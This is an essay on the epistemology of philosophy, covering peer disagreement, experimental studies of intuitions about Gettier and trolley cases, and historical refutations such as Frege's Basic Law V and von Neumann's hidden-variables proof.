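A philosopher who discovers that her peers disagree with her has to decide whether to become less confident. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic add up the same column of figures, and one gets 412 and the other 421. On conciliatory views, each should lose a good deal of confidence as soon as they compare totals, before either checks. Adam Elga thinks people should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. David Christensen thinks peers who disagree should typically move toward each other's views. Richard Feldman holds that a body of evidence generally justifies at most one belief, so peers who share their evidence cannot both be reasonable in holding opposite views.

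On steadfast views, a person who learns that her peers disagree with her may often stay as confident as she was. Thomas Kelly thinks she can reasonably believe that her peers have misjudged the evidence. Gideon Rosen argues that rationality sometimes permits more than one conclusion from the same evidence. Nicholas Rescher traces philosophical disputes to the different weights people give to virtues such as plausibility, generality and elegance, and thinks reasonable people can go on weighing them differently.

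The two camps disagree about whether a person's own assessment of the evidence can give her a reason to think that her peer made the mistake. In the arithmetic case it seems that it can't, because until someone checks, the friends have only the two totals to go on. A philosopher has more to go on, because she can study her opponent's argument and find what looks like a flaw. But her opponent has done the same with hers.

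Conciliation does not always end in agnosticism. A compatibilist might give equal weight to every respondent who chose one of the three answers on free will, and treat each as certain of their answer. She would then be 67% confident of compatibilism and could still think it more likely than not. A virtue ethicist who did the same for normative ethics would drop to 38% confidence in virtue ethics and could no longer think it more likely than not.

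The other person in a disagreement is often better informed than a peer. In *The Reflective Epistemic Renegade*, Frances considers philosophers who disagree with people they know to be their superiors on the topic. Frances thinks such disagreement is less common than most would suppose, but that the dissenter is blameworthy in a troubling number of cases. The later essay *Philosophical Renegades* extends the problem to common sense. In 2020, 8% of respondents to a question about material composition favoured nihilism, the view that things never combine into a larger thing. If they are right, nobody has hands. Frances allows that a person who learns of such a theory and still believes she has hands may know that she does, but finds a serious epistemic defect in keeping the belief. Readers who find that hard to accept may prefer to reject whatever principle leads to it.

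Brennan grants for the sake of argument that peers can reasonably disagree, because this makes no difference to the outsider. The outsider wants true beliefs, and justified ones are "a poor substitute". If the supporters of ten equally popular, incompatible theories are all justified, at least nine tenths of their justified beliefs on the subject are still false.

An outsider can foresee that, if she becomes a philosopher, she will think whichever theory she adopts more likely than its rivals, yet she now expects that theory to be false. If steadfast views are right, she may later be entitled to the confidence she predicted and distrusted, because she may have learned something from the arguments that a count of philosophers' opinions leaves out. But everyone who ended up with a different theory can explain their own change of mind in the same way.

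### Whether the argument defeats itself

Brennan draws distinctions, imagines cases and answers objections, all of which are philosophical methods. If those methods are unreliable, it seems nobody should trust an argument that uses them.

Paár distinguishes two forms of the objection that scepticism about philosophy undermines itself. The first applies to sceptics who say we should suspend judgement on every philosophical question. Their scepticism is itself a philosophical position, so they should suspend judgement about it too. A sceptic might reply that her view does not belong to philosophy, but this does not answer the second form. If we should suspend judgement wherever peers disagree, and peers disagree about that rule, then we should suspend judgement about the rule, whether or not it belongs to philosophy.

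Brennan thinks it would be embarrassing if this were philosophy's best defence, and suggests that philosophical methods may work on a small set of questions that happens to include the ones the sceptic needs. The sceptic needs some probability, an account of peers, a notion of reliability "and not much else". Paár replies that anyone could make the same exception for a favourite theory. Paár also thinks the list is too short, because Brennan relies on views about what philosophy is for, what its methods are and how to weigh truth against error, and philosophers disagree about all of these.

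Unlike general scepticism, outsider scepticism allows philosophers to keep their views, so Brennan, as a philosopher, can consistently believe it. The outsider is in a more awkward position, because to accept the argument she would have to adopt a philosophical belief because of philosophical reasoning. But she was agnostic before she heard the argument, and she can stay agnostic without accepting it.

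Frances takes the objection more seriously and gives up belief in the rule that tells peers to suspend judgement. Frances does so because of a different principle, that one should suspend judgement about any ambitious, confusing philosophical principle that applies to itself in a worrying way. But Frances still uses the original rule as a rule of thumb, believing it is close to an important truth. Paár answers that philosophers disagree about the second principle as well. Some knowingly keep a confusing theory because every alternative looks worse. They also disagree about whether the original rule is a good rule of thumb. Even suspending judgement about it is contested, since this puts Frances at odds with both those who accept the rule and those who reject it.

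Paár argues persuasively that any sceptic of this kind is a party to the dispute. But the conclusion that philosophers "can safely disagree with their colleagues" needs more support, because removing a rule against holding disputed beliefs does not make any of those beliefs more likely to be true. Seipel also considers the objection and calls it an extremely weak defence of philosophy for a similar reason. We could still wonder whether philosophy is a good way to find the truth, even if the sceptic had to rely on philosophy to argue that it isn't.

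The charge of self-defeat applies much less to the upper limit on how many philosophers can be right. That limit depends on the survey's counts and on the assumption that no more than one answer is true, and it has no implications for what anyone should believe. A philosopher who rejects every principle about peer disagreement can still work out that at least 63% of the respondents who answered the question about zombies did not choose the true answer, and that she may be one of them.

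## Judgments about imaginary cases as a source of premises

Counting philosophers' answers shows that many of them must be wrong, but it doesn't show where they went wrong. The errors are most likely in their premises, many of which come from verdicts on imagined cases. In one case, Jones seems to act freely although Black would have stopped him from doing otherwise. In another, Danielle plainly cannot pick up the blond puppy. Since 2001, researchers have presented cases like these to thousands of people, including professional philosophers, to find out what else affects the verdicts.

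### How a verdict becomes a premise

In the trolley problem, flipping a switch diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Many people think it is permissible to flip the switch but wrong to push the man, and these two verdicts support an argument:

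1. It is permissible to flip the switch.
2. It is wrong to push the man.
3. Each act kills one person and saves five.
4. So whether an act is permissible does not depend only on how many people live and die.

Premises 1 and 2 are verdicts, while premise 3 is part of the stories. Some philosophers explain the difference between the verdicts by the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. The man on the bridge is a means because his body stops the trolley, whereas the death on the sidetrack is a side effect.

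A verdict can also refute a general claim, as with Gettier's cases against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. But such stories leave out many details, and philosophers disagree about exactly what a reader judges. Anna-Sara Malmgren thinks the reader judges only that someone could have a justified true belief without knowledge. *Judgements about Thought Experiments* defends a different view, roughly that if the story came true in a normal way, the person in it would lack knowledge. On either view, two readers who fill in the details differently can reach different verdicts without either judging badly.

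Philosophers call these spontaneous judgments intuitions, and many compare their role to that of observations in science. Alvin Goldman wrote that if readers of Gettier's cases had reacted differently, "there would have been no discovery". A verdict on the footbridge case is suspect if it depends on the order of the stories, their wording, or the reader's culture or personality, since none of these makes pushing the man any better or worse. A verdict that does not depend on these factors could still be false, because everyone could share the same mistake.

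### Whether verdicts vary with culture

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, asked students from different backgrounds whether a man called Bob really knows, or only believes, that his friend Jill drives an American car. Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks her car is American. He doesn't know that the Buick has been stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The answer "really knows" came from 26% of 66 Western students, 57% of 23 East Asian students and 61% of 23 students with roots in the Indian subcontinent.

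If philosophers from one culture had been treating their own reactions as evidence about knowledge in general, much of the theory of knowledge would be in doubt. But the groups were small, and with 23 people, a result of 57% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 37% to 74%.

In *On Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Seyedsayamdost (2015) repeated the experiments with the same wording and did not find the differences. In classes at the London School of Economics, 27% of 41 East Asian students said Bob really knows, compared with 15% of 79 Western students and 15% of 34 South Asian students. The gap between the first two groups was small enough to be due to chance. In an online sample, the East Asian and Western figures were 22% and 23%. One other sample showed a difference between South Asian and Western respondents but included only 15 South Asians.

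Weinberg and his colleagues had also reported differences on two other stories between people who had and had not attended college. Those differences did not replicate either. Kim and Yuan, in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, likewise found no cultural difference in responses to the story about Bob.

Most of the students in the London classes were studying philosophy in English, so they were a poor test of how people elsewhere think. In *Gettier Across Cultures*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015) questioned 521 people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. In one of their stories, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, has not come home, and a hospital tells him that it has admitted a Mary Jones. That patient is a stranger, but his wife is in another hospital after a heart attack. Participants were asked whether Paul knows that his wife is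 in hospital, and chose between "he knows" and "he feels like he knows but doesn't actually know". In each country, between 65% and 95% chose the second answer for this story and another like it.

The agreement was weaker when the question was simply whether the character knows. Nearly two thirds of the Indian respondents, who answered in Bengali, said yes to that question. Machery and colleagues suspect that the usual Bengali word for "know" also covers something closer to belief. They also analysed only 245 of the 521 people, leaving out those who did not think the characters' beliefs were justified. This exclusion is reasonable, since a Gettier case needs a justified belief, but it means the agreement was found only among people who read the stories as philosophers intended. A later study by many of the same researchers, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, covered a much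 wider range of countries and again found that people tended to deny that the characters had knowledge.

*Registered Replication Report* (Hall, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) describes a large test that used a different type of story, in which someone correctly identifies a real object among convincing counterfeits. Student-led teams collected data in 19 countries and regions. Of the 9,440 people who finished the survey, the researchers kept 4,826, excluding the others mostly because they failed comprehension checks. Each remaining participant read three stories: one with an ordinary true belief, one with a belief that was true by luck, and one with a false belief.

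| Story | Said the character knows: ordinary true belief (%) | Belief true by luck (%) | False belief (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel identifies the species of an animal | 71 | 60 | 23 |
| Gerald sees a barn | 63 | 50 | 20 |
| Emma picks out a diamond | 35 | 18 | 10 |

In every story, fewer participants attributed knowledge when the belief was true only by luck, and the results did not vary detectably between sites. This is good evidence that people in many places are sensitive to luck when judging whether someone knows something, although most participants were young and about 70% identified as white.

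The choice of story mattered much more than the place. Luck lowered the share of people who attributed knowledge by 11 to 17 percentage points. Changing the story from Darrel to Emma lowered it by 42 points, even though both had picked out the real thing by luck. A philosopher who tested a theory only on Darrel's story would find that most people think he knows, while one who used only Emma's would find that most people think she doesn't.

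Some cultural differences may still be real. In *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey compared stories in which a character's evidence bears on the fact with stories in which it only seems to, as when the hospital tells Paul about a stranger. People are usually less willing to attribute knowledge in the second kind, but this pattern was not fully consistent between the United States and India.

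Another possible exception concerns names. In a story by Saul Kripke, the man everyone calls Gödel stole his famous theorem from a man called Schmidt, and readers have to say which man "Gödel" refers to. Machery and others reported in 2004 that Western and East Asian students tended to answer differently. Cova, Strickland and colleagues failed to reproduce that result in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (2018), but noted that other researchers had reproduced it several times, including with children.

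That failure was part of a larger project by Cova and colleagues, in which 20 research teams in eight countries repeated a representative sample of 40 studies in the field published between 2003 and 2015. About 70% of the results held up. Three of the studies that failed to replicate looked for differences between groups of people, although one of these had originally reported no difference and the replication found one. So one can't dismiss experimental evidence about intuitions as generally unreliable, but a single small study of cultural differences deserves little weight.

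### Order and wording among professional philosophers

People from different cultures can agree in their judgments and still be easily swayed. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person judged the switch case and one other case. In half the questionnaires the other case was "Push", a version of the footbridge case, and in the rest it was "Drop", in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into the trolley's path. Respondents rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

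People who judged flipping the switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, while those who had just judged Push or Drop gave it 4.2, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The average rating for Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second, or 0.18 standard deviations. The order therefore also affected how many people saw a moral difference between the two cases.

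One test of the effect of wording used a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Programme A will save 200 of them. Programme B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other respondents read a version that described the same kind of choice by how many people will die.

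| Judgment | Who | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push and the switch are equally good or bad | Everyone | Switch first: 24% | Push first: 45% |
| Drop and the switch are equally good or bad | Everyone | Switch first: 46% | Drop first: 70% |
| The switch and the other case are equally good or bad | Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | Switch first: 26% | Switch second: 56% |
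| The risky programme is better | Philosophers | "Saved": 32% | "Die": 79% |
| The risky programme is better | Non-philosophers | "Saved": 43% | "Die": 83% |

The argument from the two trolley cases works only for readers who judge the cases differently. The share of respondents who judged them the same nearly doubled when Push came first, a difference of 21 percentage points. Because the order was random, this implies that at least about a fifth of respondents would have answered differently in the other order. By the same reasoning, at least 47% of the philosophers would have answered the disease problem differently if they had seen the other wording.

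The philosophers were no less affected than the others, and the samples were large enough to reveal even a fairly small difference. Ethics specialists seemed to be affected more than other philosophers, but that comparison included only 99 of them, so this could be chance. In an earlier study, published in 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the same thing for trolley cases, for stories comparing drunk drivers who had killed someone with drunk drivers who by luck had not, and for stories comparing causing harm with failing to prevent it.

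Order and wording might sometimes be relevant. Thinking about pushing a man to his death could help a reader notice that flipping the switch also kills someone, and she might be right to change her mind. In the disease problem, both programmes save 200 people on average, so a philosopher who thinks they are equally good has to pick one arbitrarily and may let the wording decide. David Mandel suggests that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which would make the safe choice more attractive. But then the wording should have had the same effect on the second story people read as on the first. Instead, after people had seen a similar story with the opposite wording, their answers moved closer to an even split.

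Even if people learn something from the first trolley case, these results are a problem for anyone who relies on the verdicts. She would have to say which order leads to the better judgment, and she cannot tell this from the verdicts themselves. The effect may be unusual, however, since the 2020 PhilPapers survey found an order effect between the two trolley questions but not between nine other pairs.

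### Whether experts judge better

Philosophers can reply to experiments on students and the general public that perhaps only trained philosophers' verdicts should count. People trust physicists, rather than passers-by, to read a cloud chamber photograph. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this reply, known as the expertise defence, requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better, in the sense that irrelevant factors influence them less.

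The 2015 experiment tested the second requirement directly, and its results count against the defence. Of the philosophers, 77% said they already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups was detectably less affected by order than other philosophers. Half of all respondents were also told to consider other versions of each story and other ways of describing it, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order and wording effects were just as large.

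Philosophers can also differ from other people without being better judges. Tobia and colleagues found that philosophers, like other people, judged an act differently depending on whether they imagined doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. The effect was about the same size in both groups but went in opposite directions.

Evidence on whether personality is linked to philosophical judgments is mixed. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) used a knowledge test to identify experts on the free will debate and found that extraversion predicted bias in the experts' judgments about it. Yaden and Anderson later studied philosophers and found little or no link between personality and philosophical views in general.

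These results don't show that philosophers reason badly. In other studies, philosophers did better than comparison groups on simple mathematical puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence better than schoolteachers did. The answers to those tasks can be checked, but a philosopher who misjudges the footbridge case never finds out. So philosophical training may well help people notice bad inferences without making their verdicts on cases more stable.

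Fifteen seconds is also much less time than the years some philosophers spend on a case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their own results and still doubt that the order of the stories would have changed the verdicts of Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the trolley problem. But even a settled opinion may depend on which examples the person met first. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich raised this possibility when Philip Kitcher suggested to them that only intuitions formed after long discussion should count. They had no data on it, and testing it would require following philosophers through much of their education.

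### Whether philosophers rely on intuitions at all

Herman Cappelen, in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), and Max Deutsch, in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015), think that philosophers generally give reasons for their verdicts on cases, and that the strength of an argument depends on those reasons and not on how many people find the verdict obvious. The experimenters and many of their critics assume otherwise. If Cappelen and Deutsch are right, surveying reactions to Gettier's cases tells us little more about what knowledge is than surveying reactions to a proof tells us about mathematics.

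Gettier gives a reason for his judgment about one of his imaginary cases, rather than simply asking readers to share it. In the case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. Gettier judges that Smith's belief is not knowledge, because it is true on account of the coins in Smith's pocket, while Smith based it on the coins in Jones's.

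This is a fair description of how many philosophers write, and it explains why a poll of students could not have refuted Gettier. But Gettier's explanation supports his verdict only if basing a belief on the wrong coins prevents it from being knowledge, and someone who thinks Smith knows will deny this. To defend the premise, Gettier would need another argument with its own premises, and at some point he would probably have to rely on something that just seems right. Deutsch can reply that justification has to stop somewhere in every field, but scientists often stop at measurements their opponents can repeat, and philosophers have no equivalent. So Cappelen and Deutsch may have shown that the doubtful premise comes earlier in the argument than the experimenters supposed, without showing that it is any more reliable.

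Some evidence also suggests that people's reasons can depend on their verdicts. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who had judged the switch case first later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who had judged the footbridge case first. The 2015 study did not reproduce this difference, with figures of 59% and 62%. In that study, however, 32% of philosophers who had judged Drop said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them less directly, compared with 22% of those who had judged Push. These results are too inconsistent to show that philosophers generally choose principles to fit their latest verdict, but they are a reason not to assume that the principles have independent support.

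### Which verdicts are stable

Verdicts are most stable when nothing in the case supports the opposite verdict. In one case, Dave sometimes gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, and he is right about half the time. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich asked 61 Western and 8 East Asian students whether Dave knew how the coin would land on one occasion when he was right, and only two said he did. Almost everyone in Machery's four-country study agreed that a man looking at a red table in good light knows that it is red. Verdicts on cases like Paul and the hospital are also fairly stable, although they depend somewhat on how the question is asked.

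Verdicts are less stable when two considerations conflict and neither clearly outweighs the other. Flipping the switch saves five people but kills one who was in no danger. The order in which the cases were presented shifted judgments about flipping the switch about three times as much as judgments about pushing the man. The stories about counterfeits also give readers a good reason to say that the character knows, since she is looking at the real thing, and a good reason to say that she doesn't.

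Verdicts may become less reliable as cases get further from ordinary experience. Machery defends a version of this idea in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), arguing that philosophers often use unusual cases that separate features which normally go together. For example, people rarely encounter a well-supported belief that is true by luck, so they get little practice in judging such cases.

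The experiments give this idea only partial support. Pushing a man in front of a trolley is hardly more familiar than diverting one, but verdicts on it are more stable. In another strange case, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he always guesses the temperature correctly, although he doesn't know he can. In Seyedsayamdost's replications, roughly 70 to 85% of both East Asian and Western respondents denied that he knows the temperature. The case of Emma's jewellery shop is much closer to everyday life, yet only 35% of people said she knew her stone was a diamond even when nothing was wrong with the shop. Conflict between features that usually go together therefore seems to be a better guide to instability than strangeness alone, which seems a poor one. But these stories differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not design them to separate the two explanations.

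If conflict is the main cause, instability harms some arguments much more than others. A philosopher who wants to refute a general claim needs only one clear counterexample, which may be one reason why the arguments that nearly all philosophers accept are mostly negative. Explaining what knowledge is, or what makes killing wrong, requires getting the difficult cases right as well.

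## Arguments that were long accepted and then refuted

Surveys can show that many philosophers must be wrong, but not where any of them made a mistake. The best evidence of where philosophers' reasoning fails comes from a few famous arguments in which critics eventually identified the faulty step.

### Refuted or only abandoned

To refute an argument is to show that one of its premises is false or that its conclusion does not follow. If the argument needs a premise to be necessarily true, a critic only has to show that the premise could be false.

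An argument falls out of fashion when people stop believing it even though nobody has found the fault in it. In 1908 the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart argued that time is unreal. Most philosophers today do not believe this, but they still disagree about which of his steps is wrong, so the argument is unfashionable rather than refuted. Fashions can also reverse, as they did with the analytic–synthetic distinction.

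Accounts of a refutation can exaggerate how many people accepted the argument or how completely the critic refuted it, and both exaggerations occur in the best-known cases.

### Kant on the geometry of space

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) tries to explain how we can know facts about space without measuring it. One of its arguments runs roughly as follows:

1. We know for certain, without measuring anything, that Euclid's geometry is true of space. For example, we know that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees.
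2. These truths do not follow from the definitions of the words in them.
3. We could know such truths without measurement only if our own minds gave space its structure.
4. So our minds give space its structure, and everything we can ever perceive in space must fit Euclid's geometry.

Euclid's geometry had had no serious rival for two thousand years, so step 1 looked like the safest premise. Kant's account of geometry was very influential throughout the nineteenth century. The logician Gottlob Frege, who rejected Kant's view of arithmetic, still agreed with him about geometry in 1884. John Stuart Mill was among the dissenters, and thought that geometry rested on experience.

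In 1829 Nikolai Lobachevsky published a geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and in 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed that this geometry is consistent if Euclid's is. This did not refute Kant, although people sometimes say it did. If Euclid's axioms do not follow from definitions, as step 2 says, one would expect to be able to deny them without contradiction. But mathematicians could now seriously ask which geometry is true of the space we live in.

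According to Albert Einstein's 1915 general theory of relativity, the Sun slightly curves the space around it, and light that grazes the Sun's edge bends by about 1.75 seconds of arc. Half of that bending comes from the curvature of space. British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 1919 and found shifts close to Einstein's figure. Their photographs were rough, but radio astronomers have since confirmed the result very precisely, which shows that step 1 was false.

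Kant's defenders have two replies. Some appeal to Henri Poincaré's point that physicists can always keep Euclid's geometry if they suppose that unknown forces distort every ruler and light ray. That may be so, but Euclid's geometry would then be something we choose, whereas step 1 is the claim that we know it. Others suggest that Kant was describing only the space we picture in imagination, but this gives up the most interesting part of his conclusion, which was about the objects that physicists study.

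### Frege's Basic Law V

Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from logic alone. His argument in *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, the first volume of which appeared in 1893, was in outline:

1. Every concept has an extension, which is the collection of things that fall under it. Two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under both. (This is Basic Law V.)
2. Numbers are extensions. The number three, roughly speaking, is the collection of all collections that have three members.
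3. The laws of arithmetic follow from these definitions and the basic laws.
4. The basic laws, including Law V, belong to logic.
5. So arithmetic is part of logic.

Law V seems harmless. Every vixen is a female fox and every female fox is a vixen, so the collection of vixens is the same as the collection of female foxes.

In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about a contradiction. He had come across it the year before, while studying Georg Cantor's proof that there is no largest number, even among infinite numbers. Most collections are not members of themselves. The collection of all teaspoons, for instance, is not a teaspoon. Let R be the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, then it is one of the collections that are not, so it is not a member. If R is not a member of itself, then it meets the condition for membership, so it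 is a member. In symbols, with ∈ for "is a member of":

R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R

In 1902 Russell wrote to Frege about a contradiction in his system. Frege's laws imply that there is a set R of all sets that are not members of themselves. R would be a member of itself if and only if it were not, so the laws are inconsistent. Frege replied within days and added an appendix to the second volume of *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, which was already at the printer's. In 1893 he had predicted that if anyone disputed his system, it would be over Law V. He proposed a repair to that law in the appendix, but later logicians showed that the repaired law also leads to a contradiction if there are at least two objects.

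Hardly anyone had accepted Frege's argument as a whole, because few people had read it. But Russell and many mathematicians had taken for granted the assumption behind Law V, that any clear condition picks out a collection.

Most of Frege's reasoning survived the refutation. In the 1980s philosophers and logicians realised that he could have derived arithmetic from a weaker principle, that two collections have the same number exactly when one can pair off their members with none left over. Philosophers still dispute whether that principle counts as logic, so the refutation left Frege's conclusion open.

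### Von Neumann against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped that further facts, called hidden variables, fix each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what many readers took to be a proof that this was impossible. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, separate its assumptions, and in simplified form it runs:

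1. Every measurable quantity corresponds to a mathematical object called a Hermitian operator, and the sum of two quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators.
2. In any large group of systems, the average of the sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure the two quantities together.
3. It follows from 1 and 2 that in every group of systems, measurements of at least some quantities give varying results.
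4. If there were hidden variables, one could in principle sort systems into groups in which every measurement of a given quantity gave the same result.
5. So there are no hidden variables, unless quantum mechanics is false.

Step 2 was at fault. It holds for the groups of systems that physicists actually prepare, but von Neumann also needed it for the imaginary groups in step 4. In *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, Bell (1966) called the essential axioms of such proofs unreasonable and used the spin of a particle to show why.

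Measuring spin along any direction gives one of two results, written +1 and −1. In quantum mechanics, the sum of the spins along two perpendicular directions is √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them, so measuring the sum always gives +√2 or −√2. In one of the imaginary groups, every particle has the same fixed values, so the averages are just those values, and step 2 requires the value for the sum to equal the sum of the two separate values. But two values that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2. This short argument therefore seems to rule out hidden variables.

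There is no good reason to expect the values to add up, because measuring the diagonal spin is a separate experiment. The averages can add up even when the values don't. Suppose a physicist prepares many particles with spin +1 along the first direction. Along the second direction, half give +1 and half give −1, so the two averages are 1 and 0. About 85% of the particles give +√2 for the sum and 15% give −√2, so the sum averages 1, which equals 1 + 0.

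Grete Hermann, a German philosopher, had published the same criticism in 1935. According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), hardly anyone noticed it for nearly 30 years. The physicist Niels Bohr publicly endorsed von Neumann's theorem at a conference in Warsaw in 1938, as *Hidden Variables, Non Contextuality and Einstein-Locality in Quantum Mechanics* recounts. In 1952 David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory, which should have settled the matter. Yet according to *Quantum Analytical Mechanics* (2025), physicists were still generally convinced at the end of the 1950s that von Neumann had proved such theories impossible.

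Some scholars think this story is unfair to von Neumann. *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (Bub 2010) and *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks 2018) treat step 2 as a definition. If two quantities can't be measured together, their sum can't be found by measuring each and adding the results, so von Neumann defined the sum as the quantity whose average equals the sum of their averages. On this reading, the theorem is correct and shows that a hidden-variable theory cannot represent all its quantities by operators as quantum mechanics does. Golub and Lamoreaux (2024), in *Hidden Variables*, also blame a translator, who wrote "prove" where von Neumann's *prüfen* meant "examine", but they admit that Hermann probably read the German.

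Mermin and Schack answer that step 1 already defines the sum as the quantity corresponding to the sum of the operators. Given that definition, step 2 is a real claim, and it could be false of the imaginary groups without changing any prediction of quantum mechanics. *von Neumann's Theorem Revisited* (2021) sides with Bub and Dieks against Mermin and Schack.

Both sides accept von Neumann's mathematics and the possibility of hidden-variable theories, but they dispute whether the mistake was von Neumann's or his readers'. His own words support each side. Dieks quotes him writing that it would be an exaggeration to call this the end of causality, but also that there was "no reason and no excuse to keep on talking about causality". Dieks adds that leading physicists of the 1950s understood the theorem's limits, so it is hard to say how many people believed the stronger version. That version was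 unsound, whoever was responsible for it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 22% of the philosophers who answered a question about quantum mechanics favoured hidden variables, more than favoured any other listed interpretation.

### The verification criterion of meaning

In the 1920s and 1930s a group of philosophers and scientists known as the Vienna Circle, and later A. J. Ayer in Britain, tried to dispose of much traditional philosophy at a stroke. They did not say that claims such as "reality is purely spiritual" were false. They said that such claims were meaningless, for this reason:

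1. A sentence says something true or false only if its truth or falsity follows from its meaning alone, or if some possible observation would count for or against it. (This is the verification criterion.)
2. The sentences of metaphysics meet neither condition.
3. So they say nothing true or false.

Logical positivism had come to dominate philosophical discussion by the late 1930s, according to Verhaegh (2025) in *Justified True Belief*. Much of that discussion consisted of attacks on the movement, so its dominance does not mean that most philosophers agreed with it. Russell, for example, thought the positivists too extreme.

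One objection applies the criterion to itself. The criterion does not seem true by meaning alone, since people who deny it understand its words. No observation seems to count for or against it either. So by its own standard it is neither true nor false, and nobody can use it as a premise.

Rudolf Carnap came to defend the positivists' verification criterion as a proposal for how to use language, and a proposal is neither true nor false. But a metaphysician can reject the proposal without making a mistake, so the argument no longer shows that anything she says is meaningless.

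The logical positivists also had trouble wording their criterion of meaning so that it excluded metaphysics and nothing else. If a sentence is meaningful only when observation could prove it conclusively, then "all copper conducts electricity" is meaningless, because nobody can test all copper. In 1936 Ayer proposed a weaker test. A sentence passes if it can be combined with other premises to imply an observation that those premises don't imply by themselves. Isaiah Berlin soon pointed out that every sentence passes. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" and "if the Absolute is lazy, this page is white" together imply that the page is white, which the second sentence does not imply by itself. Ayer conceded the point and published a stricter test in 1946. Three years later the logician Alonzo Church showed that, given three unrelated observation sentences, for any sentence, either it or its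 denial passes the new test.

Verhaegh mentions another early complaint, that we have to understand a sentence before we can tell how to verify it. Verhaegh also notes that some historians think the Vienna Circle's views were subtler than its critics supposed. Critics refuted Ayer's precise versions of the verification criterion. They didn't prove that no version could work, but by about 1950 most philosophers had stopped expecting to see one that did.

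### Mackie on God and evil

The argument from evil that van Inwagen discusses is about vast amounts of horrendous evil. In 1955 J. L. Mackie made a bolder claim, that the existence of God contradicts the existence of any evil at all. Cohen (2025), in *The opposition of omnibenevolence towards evil*, gives a reconstruction by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, which is roughly:

1. If God exists, he is all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good.
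2. Such a being removes every evil that it can remove without losing a greater good or causing a greater evil.
3. Such a being can remove every evil in that way.
4. So if God exists, there is no evil.
5. There is evil, so God does not exist.

To prove a contradiction, Mackie needed steps 2 and 3 to be necessarily true. A theist could therefore answer him by describing a possible situation, however unlikely, in which one of them is false.

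Plantinga's 1974 free will defence replies to the argument that God's existence is logically incompatible with evil. It starts from the idea that a world with free people who sometimes do wrong may be more valuable than a world with no free people. Mackie had already asked why God did not make people who always freely choose the good, since there is no contradiction in anyone's doing so. Plantinga agreed that a world of such people is possible, but denied that God could be sure of creating it.

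Suppose Ann would steal if left free in a certain situation. She could refuse, so there is a possible world in which she freely refuses. But God cannot make that world actual, because if he caused her to refuse, she would not be refusing freely. Possibly everyone God could have created is like Ann, and would do wrong at least once if free. In that case God could not have created free people without some evil. Mackie had assumed, as Pruss (2002) puts it, that God can bring about any logically possible state of affairs.

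Plantinga's reply changed many minds. Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne, quoted by Encyclopedia.pub, wrote in 1999 that it was once widely held among philosophers that God and evil are incompatible, and that Plantinga was largely responsible for the change. In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), Mackie granted that the problem of evil does not show the central doctrines of theism to be inconsistent, but he rejected Plantinga's idea that an all-powerful God might have to accept facts about what possible people would do. Encyclopedia.pub overstates this concession when it reports that Mackie conceded defeat.

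The reputation of Plantinga's reply to Mackie is a little puzzling, because the reply depends on incompatibilism. If people can act freely even when something determines what they do, God could have caused everyone to do right freely. Cohen, an incompatibilist, accepts that Plantinga's appeal to free will would then apparently not undermine Mackie's argument. Yet most philosophers favour compatibilism. Perhaps many of them reject Mackie's argument for a simpler reason. He had to prove that God could not possibly have a good reason to allow evil, and they may doubt that anyone has.

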